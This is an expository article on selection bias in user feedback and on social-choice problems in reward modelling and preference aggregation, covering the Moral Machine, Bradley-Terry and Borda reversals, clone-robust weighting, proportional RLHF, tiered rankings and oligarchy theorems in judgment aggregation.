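Visitors to the Moral Machine saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups would die, such as an elderly pedestrian or a child. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reported about 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

Volunteers chose to visit the website, but it generated the dilemmas partly at random, so they did not pick only those on which they had strong views, as people do when they rate chatbot answers. The researchers could therefore measure how a character's age or sex affected participants' decisions.

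Other people might not decide the same way as the volunteers, most of whom were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. About 490,000 volunteers filled in an optional survey about themselves. Awad and colleagues used such information to reweight part of the data to match a population, and took the result as a good sign of reliability. But they warned policymakers not to treat the findings as definitive evidence of what societies prefer.

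As with polls, reweighting cannot correct for differences within groups, for example if people interested in moral puzzles hold different moral views from others in their group. It also requires data on people's characteristics, which most volunteers did not provide.

The size of the dataset makes the results look more certain than they are. Across all volunteers, the chance of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than the chance of sparing old ones, with a standard error of less than 0.1 points. That standard error covers only chance variation among people like the volunteers. Suppose 3 million volunteers stand in for 5 billion adults who are evenly divided on some dilemma. A correlation of 0.005 between opinion and taking part would shift the result by about ten points, according to the identity that the first section applied to election polls. A gap as large as the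 one for age could still be real despite such an error, but smaller ones might not be.

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues included only those with at least 100 respondents, which left 130. This minimum reduces random error, but 100 students from one capital city would meet it as easily as a random sample of the country. It also tends to exclude small countries and those where few people use the internet. Each country counts once in the comparison, however many people took part, but countries with more volunteers have more influence on the worldwide averages.

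The website also gave volunteers no way to say that two groups deserved equal treatment. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray added that option, and people overwhelmingly wanted cars to ignore sex, age and social status. A representative sample given the same forced choices would not have revealed this.

Uneven coverage matters more when developers use volunteers' decisions to build a system. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) used data from 1.3 million Moral Machine volunteers to predict how each would judge new dilemmas, then combined the predictions into one decision. People who never visited the website had no influence on that decision.

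### Asking a random sample

A developer can avoid most self-selection by asking randomly chosen users for ratings. X does something similar when it requests ratings of Community Notes from randomly chosen contributors.

If the chatbot in the example asked 100 random users of the old version and all replied, about 90 would be satisfied, with a standard error of three points. In practice, some would ignore the request. Suppose 60% of delighted and angry users reply but only 40% of content ones. The developer then receives 44 ratings, of which 38, or 86%, are positive. This is four points from the true figure, compared with 16 for the volunteered ratings, because the groups' response rates now differ by a factor of 1.5 instead of 20.

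The developer also knows how many people did not reply. Without assuming anything about them, it can conclude that between 38% and 94% of the people asked are satisfied. The same calculation for the volunteered ratings gives a range of 3% to 99% of all users.

The request for a rating has to appear at moments that do not depend on how the conversation is going. A request that appears only after long conversations will miss people who got a good answer right away and people who gave up. The developer must also decide whether to sample people or conversations, because sampling conversations gives heavy users more influence. Each request interrupts someone, so a developer would want to ask rarely, and uncommon kinds of conversation would then get few ratings.

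### Modelling the chance of answering

Another remedy is to divide each rating's weight by its chance of being given, as Ueda and colleagues did with crowdsourced labels. In the example, each rating from a delighted user would count 5 times, each from an angry user 10 times and each from a content user 100 times, which recovers the true numbers on average. But only about eight content users rate, and chance variation in that number would typically move the estimate of 800 content users by about 280.

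A larger dataset would reduce the noise, but the developer would still need to know the response rates. Ueda and colleagues estimated them from records of who had labelled which items, but those records cannot be used to work out how response rates depend on unrecorded opinions. The chatbot's log is even less informative, because it contains only 28 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down and doesn't separate delighted users from content ones.

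Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, set out what is missing. A log gives two numbers, the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They depend on three unknowns, which are the share of satisfied users and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. If κ is the response rate of dissatisfied users divided by that of satisfied ones, their equations imply that

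true odds of satisfaction = κ × (thumbs-up / thumbs-down)

The log in the example gives 28/10, or 2.8. The estimate then depends entirely on κ.

| Assumed κ | Estimated share satisfied |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 2.5 | 88% |
| 3.2 (the true value) | 90% |
| 6 | 94% |

Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, group conversations by topic and make the rough assumption that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, with room for variation between topics. They tested this on answers that GPT-4 had already scored, of which 62.5% counted as good. They hid the scores and simulated users who were more likely to rate bad answers than good ones. The table shows the error of each estimate in percentage points.

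| Highest possible κ in any topic | Raw ratings | Reweighted by topic | With assumed response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Reweighting by topic has the same limit as reweighting polls by group. Using assumed response rates helps when opinion affects who answers within a topic, but makes the estimate worse when it doesn't. It also leaves much uncertainty, as in the third row, where the method put the share of good answers between 38% and 72%.

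The test was favourable to the method, because the simulated response rate for good answers also averaged 7%. For real products, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest basing the assumptions on a company's records. They set κ to the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up, which would be correct if half of all users were satisfied. But putting that κ into the formula above always gives true odds of 1, or 50% satisfied. They reply that the assumptions are loose enough to allow for other levels of satisfaction. Even so, in the example, where true satisfaction is 90%, the estimate would be centred on 50%.

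Experiments can provide better evidence about who answers. The selection model published by the economist James Heckman in 1979 has one equation for whether a person answers and another for the person's opinion, and lets the two be related. To estimate that relationship reliably, an analyst needs something that affects whether people answer but not what they think. A developer could create this by showing a random half of users a more prominent rating button. If the share of thumbs-up rises along with the response rate, the additional raters are happier than the usual ones. Estimating the views of people who don't rate even when the button is prominent still requires assuming that the pattern continues.

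A small random sample can also supply the missing κ. If the sample shows that about 90% of users are satisfied, the developer can calculate from the volunteered ratings that κ is 3.2, then use it to correct the much larger volume of ordinary feedback. But κ may change whenever the model does. Under the new version in the example, the old κ would give an estimate of 91% satisfied, although the true share has fallen to 85%. The developer would therefore need a new random sample after each major update.

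## Reward models trained on uneven comparisons

A reward model can learn different values from the same opinions even when every annotator answers sincerely and nobody declines to answer. Its scores depend on which outputs people compare and on who compares them.

### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose annotators compare outputs i and j a total of n_ij times, and i wins a share w_ij of those comparisons. If r_i is the score of output i and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the model predicts that i wins a share σ(r_i − r_j). The logarithm of the probability of all the choices is

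Σ n_ij × [w_ij × ln σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − w_ij) × ln σ(r_j − r_i)]

with one term for each pair. At the best fit, the derivative with respect to every score is zero. The derivative of ln σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), so for output i the condition simplifies to

Σ_j n_ij × σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j n_ij × w_ij

The left side is the number of comparisons the model predicts i will win, and the right side is the number i won. The best fit therefore matches each output's total number of wins but may be wrong about individual pairs. Pairs that annotators compare often have more influence on these totals, and pairs they never compare have none.

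If annotators compare all pairs equally often, n_ij cancels. An imaginary comparison of each output with itself adds half a win to both sides of the equation. The left side is then the sum of σ(r_i − r_j) over all outputs j, which is the same increasing function of r_i for every output i. An output with more total wins must therefore have a higher score.

Ranking by total wins is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point each time a voter ranks a rival lower. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the balance condition to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that preference learning for language models follows the Borda count even when annotators disagree. The proof assumes unlimited data, a separate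 score for each output, and pairs chosen uniformly at random.

### A reversal with no change of opinion

Suppose people prefer output A to B 55% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, B has 0.45 + 0.90 = 1.35 expected wins, A has 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.15, and C has 0.50, so B ranks first.

If nobody compares B with C, the model can match the other two pairs exactly. A then leads B by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, and leads C by ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41, so A ranks first. The order of A and B changes when annotators compare B with C one-fifth as often as the other pairs. In the table, C's score is set to zero.

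| How often annotators compare B with C | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted wins for B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As often as the other pairs | 0.96 | 1.25 | 78% |
| One-fifth as often | 0.62 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Never | 0.41 | 0.20 | 55% |

These figures could come from people with clear preferences. They fit a group of 100 people in which 45 rank the outputs A, B, C, 10 rank them A, C, B, five rank them B, A, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A is the first choice of 55 people and beats each rival by a majority, but 40 people put it last. The Borda count favours B because it rewards broad acceptability. According to Halpern and colleagues, critics of the rule complain that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

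Choosing equal coverage therefore also affects the result. Leaving out the comparison of B with C happens to give the majority's favourite, but it makes the model greatly underestimate how much people prefer B to C.

Uneven coverage can arise without any plan because developers usually use a language model to generate the pool of outputs being compared. An output's Borda score is its chance of beating a random output from that pool. If A and B are equally common in the pool, the top-ranked output changes from A to B when C's share rises above a seventh. Switching to a better model that rarely produces C could therefore change which output ranks first.

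Training can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. In the idealised form of RLHF, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(k × score). The more the developer lets the model move from its starting point, the larger k is. With equal coverage, B's score is 0.29 higher than A's. If k is 10 and the original model gave A and B equally often, the trained model gives B about 19 times as often as A, even though most people prefer A.

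Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the rule, so that outputs are ranked by how many pairwise majorities they win. A wins two and B wins one, so A would rank first even with equal coverage.

### Uneven coverage of prompts

A real reward model has to score outputs it has never seen, so it learns features that apply to many prompts instead of learning each output's score separately. As a result, frequent comparisons on one kind of prompt can change its scores on another.

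As a simplified example, suppose a reward model can detect only the length of an answer. In 90 comparisons of replies to a greeting, everyone prefers the shorter reply. In ten comparisons of explanations of a tax rule, everyone prefers the longer explanation. If the difference in length is always the same, the model learns that the shorter answer has a 90% chance of being preferred. It then gives the shorter tax explanation a higher score, even though every annotator preferred the longer one.

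Richer models can better separate the two cases, but the problem remains. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a proof that reward models built as weighted sums of fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference, even when the developer has every annotator's opinion on every pair. Later work extended the result to more flexible models. Such a reversal could not happen if each output had its own score and coverage were equal, because an output that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda count.

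### Near-duplicate outputs

Language models often produce several answers that differ only slightly in wording. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding such near-duplicates, or approximate clones, can substantially change the scores of other outputs under standard training.

They illustrated this with descriptions of Paris that focused on romance, art or food. A language model, GPT-4o mini, was used to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator. The first type, 40% of the population, preferred romance, then art, then food. The second, 30%, preferred food, then romance, then art. The third, also 30%, preferred art, then food, then romance.

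The researchers made one dataset of 1,000 comparisons with these three topics and another of the same size that added a fourth topic, restaurants, which is nearly the same as food. If annotators follow their rankings exactly and treat restaurants as food, the balance condition gives the following expected wins.

| Topics | Romance | Art | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance, art, food | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
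| Romance, art, food, restaurants | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Art beats food 70% of the time, while romance loses to food 60% of the time, so adding a second food topic helps art more than romance. As this calculation predicts, the trained reward models scored romance highest on the first dataset and art highest on the second. Someone who wanted art to win could therefore have added more descriptions of food.

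Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each output by how unusual it is. They represent outputs as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. An output's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other output in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two outputs' weights.

For example, three outputs at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth at (0.9, 1), close to the third, gives weights of 0.34, 0.24, 0.025 and 0.395. The two similar outputs have a combined weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the third had alone. In the Paris example, dividing one topic's weight between food and restaurants would restore the original ranking.

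With these weights, a new output that is close enough to an existing one receives nearly the same score and changes the other scores by as little as the designer requires. This guarantee assumes that the observed win rate for every pair matches the population's, and that each person's opinion changes gradually across the space. In the Paris test, the weighted method gave each topic roughly the same average score with and without restaurants.

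The second assumption can fail when a small change in wording reverses the meaning. Adding "not" to medical advice may barely move it in the space but make it dangerous. The developer also has to decide what counts as the whole space. An output in a region with few sensible answers can get a large weight, so a few careless judgments of it would have a large effect. Procaccia and colleagues tried two definitions of the space and found the weighted method stable under both.

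The Paris population was also unusually sensitive to duplicates. Majorities prefer romance to art, art to food, and food to romance, so no topic beats both others, and the totals are close. The researchers say their test does not show how often duplicates cause problems in practice. They also suggest grouping similar outputs before training, because a newly generated answer often appears in just one comparison, far fewer than the theory requires.

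### Who compares which outputs

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that helps American students apply to college. The company behind it asks customers whether they want information about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other information, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms students who need the money.

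Suppose 80% of a company's customers are high-income students who prefer other content to information about grants, and the rest are low-income students who prefer information about grants. In 100 comparisons from a random sample of customers, other content would win about 80 times, giving it a reward lead of 1.39 points. If 60% of all students are low-income, the company has too few judgments from them. Adding 100 comparisons from low-income students would bring the total to 120 wins for grants and 80 for other content, and grants would lead by 0.41 points. If the company has recorded each annotator's income, reweighting by group would have the same effect, provided the low-income customers resemble other low-income students.

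But if 80% of all students really are high-income, better coverage would not help. The comparisons would accurately show that most students prefer other content, but they would not show how much more the grants matter to the minority. The company would need to ask how important the information is or show different content to different students.

The groups can also judge different pairs. Suppose half of the population ranks three outputs A, B, C and the other half ranks them B, C, A. If a developer asks only the first half to compare A with B, and only the second half to compare A with C, then A always beats B and C always beats A. The reward model therefore ranks C first and B last, although everyone prefers B to C. Checking each group's share of the judgments would not reveal the problem, because the two groups contributed equally. A developer can avoid this by assigning pairs to annotators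 at random.

### One or two answers per person

Preference datasets often do not record which annotator gave which answer, so they may contain as few as one usable comparison per person. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, study what a developer can learn from such data.

In the model, each output has a list of numerical features, such as how blunt or formal it is, and each person has a weight for every feature. How much a person likes an output is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that person's weight for it. A comparison tests one direction in the space of features, given by the difference between the two outputs. For instance, one output might be blunter and more formal than the other.

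One comparison per person is enough to find the population's average weights, and therefore the output with the highest average value. Suppose one person answers many comparisons in random directions, and the developer averages the directions of the chosen outputs. Anything unrelated to the person's weights cancels out by symmetry, so the average points in the direction of those weights. Averaging over many people who each answer one random comparison gives the direction of the population's average weights.

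A developer who collects only one comparison from each person cannot tell how divided people are. Suppose half of a population wants blunt answers, half wants gentle ones, and nobody cares about formality. In a second population, half want formal answers, half want casual ones, and nobody cares about bluntness. The developer asks one question that compares a blunt, formal answer with a gentle, casual one, and another that compares a blunt, casual answer with a gentle, formal one.

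| | Divided over bluntness | Divided over formality |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the blunt answer to the first question | 50% | 50% |
| Choose the blunt answer to the second question | 50% | 50% |
| Choose blunt both times or gentle both times | 100% | 0% |

If different people answer the two questions, both populations produce the same data, so the developer cannot tell whether a very blunt answer would upset half the users or none. If each person answers both questions and the developer can link the answers, the two populations are easy to distinguish.

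Ge and colleagues prove more generally that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full distribution of weights in the population. One graded question per person, asking whether they strongly prefer an answer, is also enough. If two answers differ only in bluntness, half of the first population would strongly prefer the blunt one, but nobody in the second would. The graded question works only if everyone means the same thing by "strongly" and the developer controls how much the two answers differ.

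The results describe what is possible in principle with enough people. They assume that the developer can produce comparisons in every direction, so they do not apply if, for example, no two answers in the data differ in formality. The model also assumes that everyone's weights have the same overall size, which rules out some people caring more than others about everything. Procaccia and colleagues prove that without such assumptions, with two kinds of annotator and only two outputs, no method can reliably recover even the average strength of preference, however many comparisons it has.

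Storing an anonymous code for each annotator would be a cheap improvement, and the PRISM dataset already links ratings to people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect disagreement without such links. Their method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each output instead of just one. They tested it on data that combined annotations made under two sets of instructions, one to prefer helpful answers and the other to prefer refusals of harmful requests. The method identified outputs on which the two goals conflicted. Giving those outputs low scores made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to disguised harmful requests. However, Ge and colleagues' result implies that no method can measure disagreement from unlinked comparisons in every case.

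### Outputs in proportion to support

A developer may not want a single answer to win every time. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, standard RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the starting model always gives the first. So does Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model's answers to hold up in comparisons against any rival model's. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead aim for a model that gives each answer about as often as people rank it first.

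Pairwise comparisons do not determine exactly how many people rank an answer first. The percentages in the earlier example of A, B and C also fit a second population, in which 45 people rank the answers A, B, C, 10 rank them C, A, B, 15 rank them B, A, C, and 30 rank them B, C, A. C is the first choice of 10% of this population, but of nobody in the original one.

Comparisons set an upper limit on the share of people who rank an output first. Those people must prefer it to every rival, so their share cannot exceed the output's lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues give each output a probability proportional to this limit.

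| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices in the original population | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| First choices in the second population | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lowest win rate | 55% | 45% | 10% |
| Probability under the proportional method | 50% | 41% | 9% |

In both populations, every output appears at least 91% as often as exact proportionality would require. The guarantee is weaker when there are many options, because the limits can add up to far more than 100%. For some populations, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M of exact proportionality, where M is the number of options. With ten options, that is 20%.

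The method also limits how much a group gains by misreporting its preferences. A group that makes up a share w of the population cannot raise the probability of its favourite above (w + 1)/2, so a group with 20% of the population could not raise it above 60%.

The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 comparisons at a time. They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on simulated opinions about colours and on general prompts, for which GPT-4.1 simulated annotators who differed in the expertise or style they preferred. They compared the method with standard RLHF for films and with direct preference optimization for the language model. The win rate in the table is the chance that people prefer the result to a random film or, for the language model, to the original model's answer. To measure proportionality, the researchers divided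 how often each group's favourite appears by the group's share of the population and took the lowest ratio.

| Task | Standard: win rate | Standard: proportionality | Proportional: win rate | Proportional: proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 78% | 0 | 60% | 0.49 |
| Colours | 86% | 0.00 | 62% | 0.09 |
| Expertise | 77% | 0.13 | 76% | 0.14 |
| Style | 85% | 0.38 | 84% | 0.50 |

The film results show a clear trade-off, with much better representation but an 18-point fall in the win rate. The language-model results are less encouraging. On colours, the worst-represented group saw its favourite less than a tenth as often as its size would justify, and on expertise the method made almost no difference. Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker trade-off on the general prompts partly to noise from GPT-4.1, which also had to classify the trained model's answers. They provide a setting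 that lets developers move gradually from proportional outputs towards the majority's favourite.

A model trained this way reflects views in proportion to their share among the annotators, who may not resemble the public. If low-income students supply 20% of the judgments but make up 60% of all students, the method would aim to give their views a 20% share. The model also gives different answers to different people at random, which may suit a question about colours but not one about the safe dose of a medicine.

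### The case for standard training

Standard RLHF has produced widely used models despite these failures. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why it works so well when it can violate basic principles of voting theory, such as the principle that an output should rank first if a majority prefers it to each of the others. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao, Shi and colleagues show that RLHF satisfies this principle if a single evaluator labels each comparison. This is realistic when every pair of answers is new. But the majority recorded for a pair is then one person's choice, and in the example above, 45% of people would choose B over A.

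Another defence concerns how useful the trained model is on average. Researchers measure this by distortion, which is the average value of the best possible model's answers divided by that of the trained model's answers. A distortion of 2 means people get half the value they could have had. The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports that in the worst case, the distortion of RLHF without a penalty for drift grows at least in proportion to how sharply people's choices respond to differences in value. Nash learning's worst-case distortion is about half that lower bound, and no rule that uses one comparison per person can do better.

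*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* argues that such losses are usually avoidable. When the outputs in the training data have the same distribution as those the model produced before RLHF, the model's average usefulness after RLHF can come close to the maximum. When the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the difference is extreme. This is a reason to collect comparisons of the model's own recent answers instead of reusing old data from a different model.

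The condition concerns which outputs people compare, so meeting it does not correct for groups missing from the data. The average result can also be good even when a few people are seriously harmed. If training makes a chatbot one point more useful to 90 users and five points less useful to the other ten, the average rises by 0.4. A developer would have to measure the results for those ten separately to notice the loss, which requires enough judgments from people like them.

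## Rankings that leave some comparisons undecided

A reward model scores every output, so it ranks even pairs that nobody has compared. A rule for combining people's judgments can instead leave two items unranked relative to each other when too few people support either order. X similarly holds back a Community Note that has too few ratings, but it decides on each note separately. Leaving gaps in a ranking is harder because a decision about one pair can conflict with decisions about others.

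### Tiers instead of a full ranking

*Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) proposes a rule that sorts items into tiers. Items in a higher tier rank above items in a lower one, and the rule leaves items in the same tier unranked relative to each other. The designer sets a limit on dissent, which must be below half. With a limit of 20%, at most 20% of the judges may disagree with each comparison in the result.

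1. For each pair of items, it counts the objections to each order. A judge objects to putting X above Y if they prefer Y, call the two a tie, or have given no answer.
2. If the objections to putting X above Y exceed the limit, it rules that order out and draws an arrow from Y to X.
3. If a chain of arrows leads from one item to another and back again, it puts all the items in the loop into one tier.
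4. The arrows between any two tiers now all point the same way, and the algorithm orders the tiers accordingly.

The result contains as many comparisons as any set of tiers can within the limit.

The rule treats a judge who gives no answer as objecting to both orders, which is the most cautious way to treat a missing answer. Kadekodi and colleagues prove that every comparison the rule makes therefore holds whatever the missing judges later answer. Their answers can split a tier, but they can't merge two tiers or reverse their order. Adding a new item can merge tiers but can't split or reverse them.

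### Five judges and one missing comparison

Suppose five judges compare A, B and C. Judges 1 and 2 rank them A, B, C. Judge 3 ranks them A, C, B, and judge 4 ranks them B, A, C. Judge 5 prefers both A and B to C but has not compared A with B.

| Order | Recorded objections | Objections including the blank |
|---|---|---|
| A above B | 1 | 2 |
| B above A | 3 | 4 |
| A above C | 0 | 0 |
| C above A | 5 | 5 |
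| B above C | 1 | 1 |
| C above B | 4 | 4 |

If the limit is one judge in five, the rule cannot rank A and B against each other, so they share a tier above C. If the limit is two in five, it ranks all three. The next table shows what happens when judge 5 answers.

| Judge 5 on A and B | Limit of one in five | Limit of two in five |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | A and B together, then C | A, then B, then C |
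| Prefers A | A, then B, then C | A, then B, then C |
| Calls a tie | A and B together, then C | A, then B, then C |
| Prefers B | A and B together, then C | A, then B, then C |

Leaving judge 5 out of the count for A and B would be less safe. With a 30% limit on dissent, A would rank above B, because only one of the other four judges (25%) objects. If judge 5 then preferred B, dissent would rise to 40% and that ranking would have to be withdrawn.

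At a limit of zero, the algorithm puts all three items in one tier, although all five judges prefer A to C. It cannot rank B against A or C, and a tiered ranking cannot place A above C while leaving B undecided against both. Kadekodi and colleagues describe the ranking at this limit as showing every comparison on which all judges agree, but here it leaves out the preference for A over C, so a shared tier does not prove that the judges disagree about a pair.

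The guarantee also covers missing answers but not wrong ones. With a limit of 40%, if three of five judges prefer A to B, the rule puts A above B, but the order reverses if one of those three switches sides. This contradicts Kadekodi and colleagues' suggestion that comparisons at that limit would still hold if 40% of preferences changed.

### Results on five datasets

Kadekodi and colleagues tested the rule on five datasets. In one, 100 sports journalists had voted for the NBA's coach of the year. Each named a top three from seven coaches, so every ballot left the other four unordered and six of the 21 pairs (28.6%) blank. The other datasets had no missing preferences. In one of the two academic datasets, the "judges" were five published rankings of law schools. In the other, they were five fields of computer science, each with its own ranking of departments.

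The table gives the results at the highest useful limit below half. The last two columns show the share of individual preferences that each ranking contradicts.

| Items | Judges | Tiers | Items in top tier | Undecided pairs | Contradicted: selective | Contradicted: Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 NBA coaches | 100 | 4 | 1 | 28.6% | 6.4% | 8.3% |
| 39 seasons of the TV show Survivor | 6 | 5 | 1 | 42.5% | 0.2% | 6.8% |
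| 20 law schools | 5 | 15 | 2 | 4.2% | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| 175 computer science departments | 5 | 3 | 1 | 95.5% | 0.1% | 12.3% |
| 10 kinds of sushi | 5,000 | 10 | 1 | 0% | 42.6% | 42.6% |

The selective rankings contradict fewer preferences partly because they make fewer comparisons. For the NBA coaches, the rule ordered 71.4% of pairs and contradicted about 9% of preferences on those pairs. That is slightly more than the Borda count contradicted across all pairs. The sushi ranking is complete only because the limit was just under half. At a limit of zero, all ten kinds of sushi share a tier.

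To test stability, the researchers randomly dropped 10% of individual preferences and recalculated each ranking, repeating this 100 times. No selective comparison reversed. The Borda count reversed 4.8% of pairs for the NBA coaches and between 0% and 1.6% elsewhere. The Kemeny method, which looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest preferences, reversed 29.5% of law school pairs.

These figures do not count comparisons that became undecided, which the paper's appendix reports separately. On every dataset except the NBA's, the share of pairs that became undecided equals the share that the rule had originally ordered, which was 95.8% for law schools and 100% for sushi. In a typical trial, then, losing a tenth of the preferences collapsed the whole ranking into one tier, and the rule avoided reversals by no longer ordering any pairs.

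The collapse follows from how the rule treats blanks. If half or more of the judges have not judged an item, the objections to ranking it above or below any other item exceed every permitted limit. The item then shares a tier with every other item, which puts them all in one tier. In the example above, a fourth item that only two of the five judges had seen would have this effect. In most consultations on Polis or Make.org, participants vote on a small fraction of the statements, so a single tier would be almost inevitable. A designer could first apply a hard quorum, removing items that too few participants have judged. Kadekodi and colleagues regard the collapse as an accurate warning but accept that it makes the method impractical for large, sparse datasets. They suggest adding assumptions about the missing preferences or collecting judgments more efficiently.

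They also used a version of the method to train a classifier on 350 chatbot conversations that people had labelled toxic, benign or unsure. They combined the labels of five people and tested the classifier against those of 118 others. Its average error was 39.9%, compared with 44.5% for one trained on Borda labels. But this version treats people who express no preference between two conversations as deferring to those who do. If four people call both conversations toxic and a fifth calls only the first toxic, the fifth person alone decides which ranks as more toxic. The limit on dissent therefore loses its usual meaning, and the guarantee about missing preferences no longer applies.

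### Groups that judge linked propositions

Ranking is one case of a more general problem, in which a group judges several logically connected propositions. Gärdenfors (2006), in *A Representation Theorem for Voting with Logical Consequences*, gives the example of a court that must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the client broke it. The client is liable if both are true.

| | Valid contract | Client broke it | Client is liable |
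|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | yes | no | no |
| Juror 2 | no | yes | no |
| Juror 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each juror is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. The same problem occurs when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

*Aggregation of binary evaluations* (Dokow and Holzman, 2010) studies groups that must answer yes or no to every question. It shows that, for many sets of linked questions, the only rules that decide each question separately and respect unanimity are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one person's judgments.

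The group could avoid this problem by leaving some questions open. If the court accepted only propositions that all three jurors accept, it would accept none here. Gärdenfors argued for allowing such gaps, because a group has no reason to take a position on a question nobody has an opinion about. But he proved that allowing them improves the result only from dictatorship to oligarchy, in which a fixed set of people decides and the group accepts whatever they all accept.

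The main step of his proof shows why power concentrates. A set of people is decisive if the group accepts every proposition that all members of the set accept. Suppose two decisive sets overlap, and everyone in the overlap accepts x. Suppose also that the other members of the first set accept an unrelated proposition y, while the other members of the second reject it. Everyone in the first set then accepts "x or y", and everyone in the second accepts "x or not y". The group must accept both, and together they imply x. If the group's view of x cannot depend on what people think about y, the overlap alone must be decisive. Repeating the argument leads to the smallest decisive set, which is the oligarchy.

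### The exact conditions

Gärdenfors required an infinite list of propositions and did not rule out that the group might accept some things that the oligarchs do not all accept. Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, removed both limitations. Their main theorem places four conditions on the rule:

- **Universal domain:** the rule gives a result for every combination of individual judgments, provided that each person is consistent and answers every question.
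- **Deductive closure:** the group accepts every proposition on the list that follows from those it has accepted.
- **Unanimity preservation:** if everyone holds exactly the same set of judgments, the group adopts it.
- **Independence:** whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on which people accept that proposition.

The propositions must also be linked in two ways. First, leaving aside propositions that are true or false by logic alone, a chain of conditional entailments must lead from every proposition on the list to every other. One proposition conditionally entails another if it implies the other when combined with further propositions from the list that are consistent with the first proposition and, separately, with the denial of the second. Second, the list must contain a contradictory set of propositions that becomes consistent if any one is removed, and also if some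 even number of them are negated.

Preferences among three or more options meet both requirements. "A is better than B" conditionally entails "A is better than C", because the first statement entails the second when combined with "B is better than C". The cycle "A is better than B, B is better than C, C is better than A" is contradictory, but reversing its first two statements gives the consistent ranking C, B, A.

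When all these conditions hold, the only possible rules are oligarchies, in which the group accepts exactly what all the oligarchs accept. If the group must also answer every question, there can be only one oligarch, a dictator. If the rule must treat everyone equally, everyone is an oligarch, and the group accepts only what everyone accepts. Dokow and Holzman independently reached the same conclusion in *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions* (2010). They found that when the links between questions force dictatorship if abstentions are not allowed, the same links force oligarchy if abstentions are allowed.

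The theorem also holds when individuals may leave questions open, as long as the group's view of a proposition is allowed to depend on who rejects it as well as who accepts it. If an oligarch leaves a question open, the group does too, while an abstention by anyone else has no effect. If a thousand people have equal power, a single abstention leaves the question open.

Asking people how confident they are does not help either. *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (2023) shows that the same two requirements on the list lead to oligarchy when a group turns its members' degrees of confidence into yes-or-no beliefs.

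The court's three propositions do not meet the first requirement, because no chain leads from a denial to an affirmation. Dietrich and List show that oligarchies are still the only option if the group must use the same method for every proposition.

Christoff and Grossi (2017) show in *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy* that when questions have no logical links, a simple majority of those who vote gives consistent results. They also show that this rule leaves the fewest cases undecided among rules with the same threshold for acceptance and rejection. For example, if three people can each vote yes, vote no or abstain, there are 27 combinations. A majority rule leaves seven undecided, requiring unanimity among those who vote leaves 13, and requiring all three to vote the same way leaves 25.

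Selective preference aggregation treats all judges equally and can rank items without unanimity, so it must break one of the four conditions, and the one it breaks is independence. In the five-judge example, all the judges prefer A to C, but A and C share a tier at a limit of zero because of how the judges rank B. If everyone had placed B between A and C, A would have ranked above C. Dietrich and List suggest that giving up independence is perhaps the best way to avoid oligarchy.

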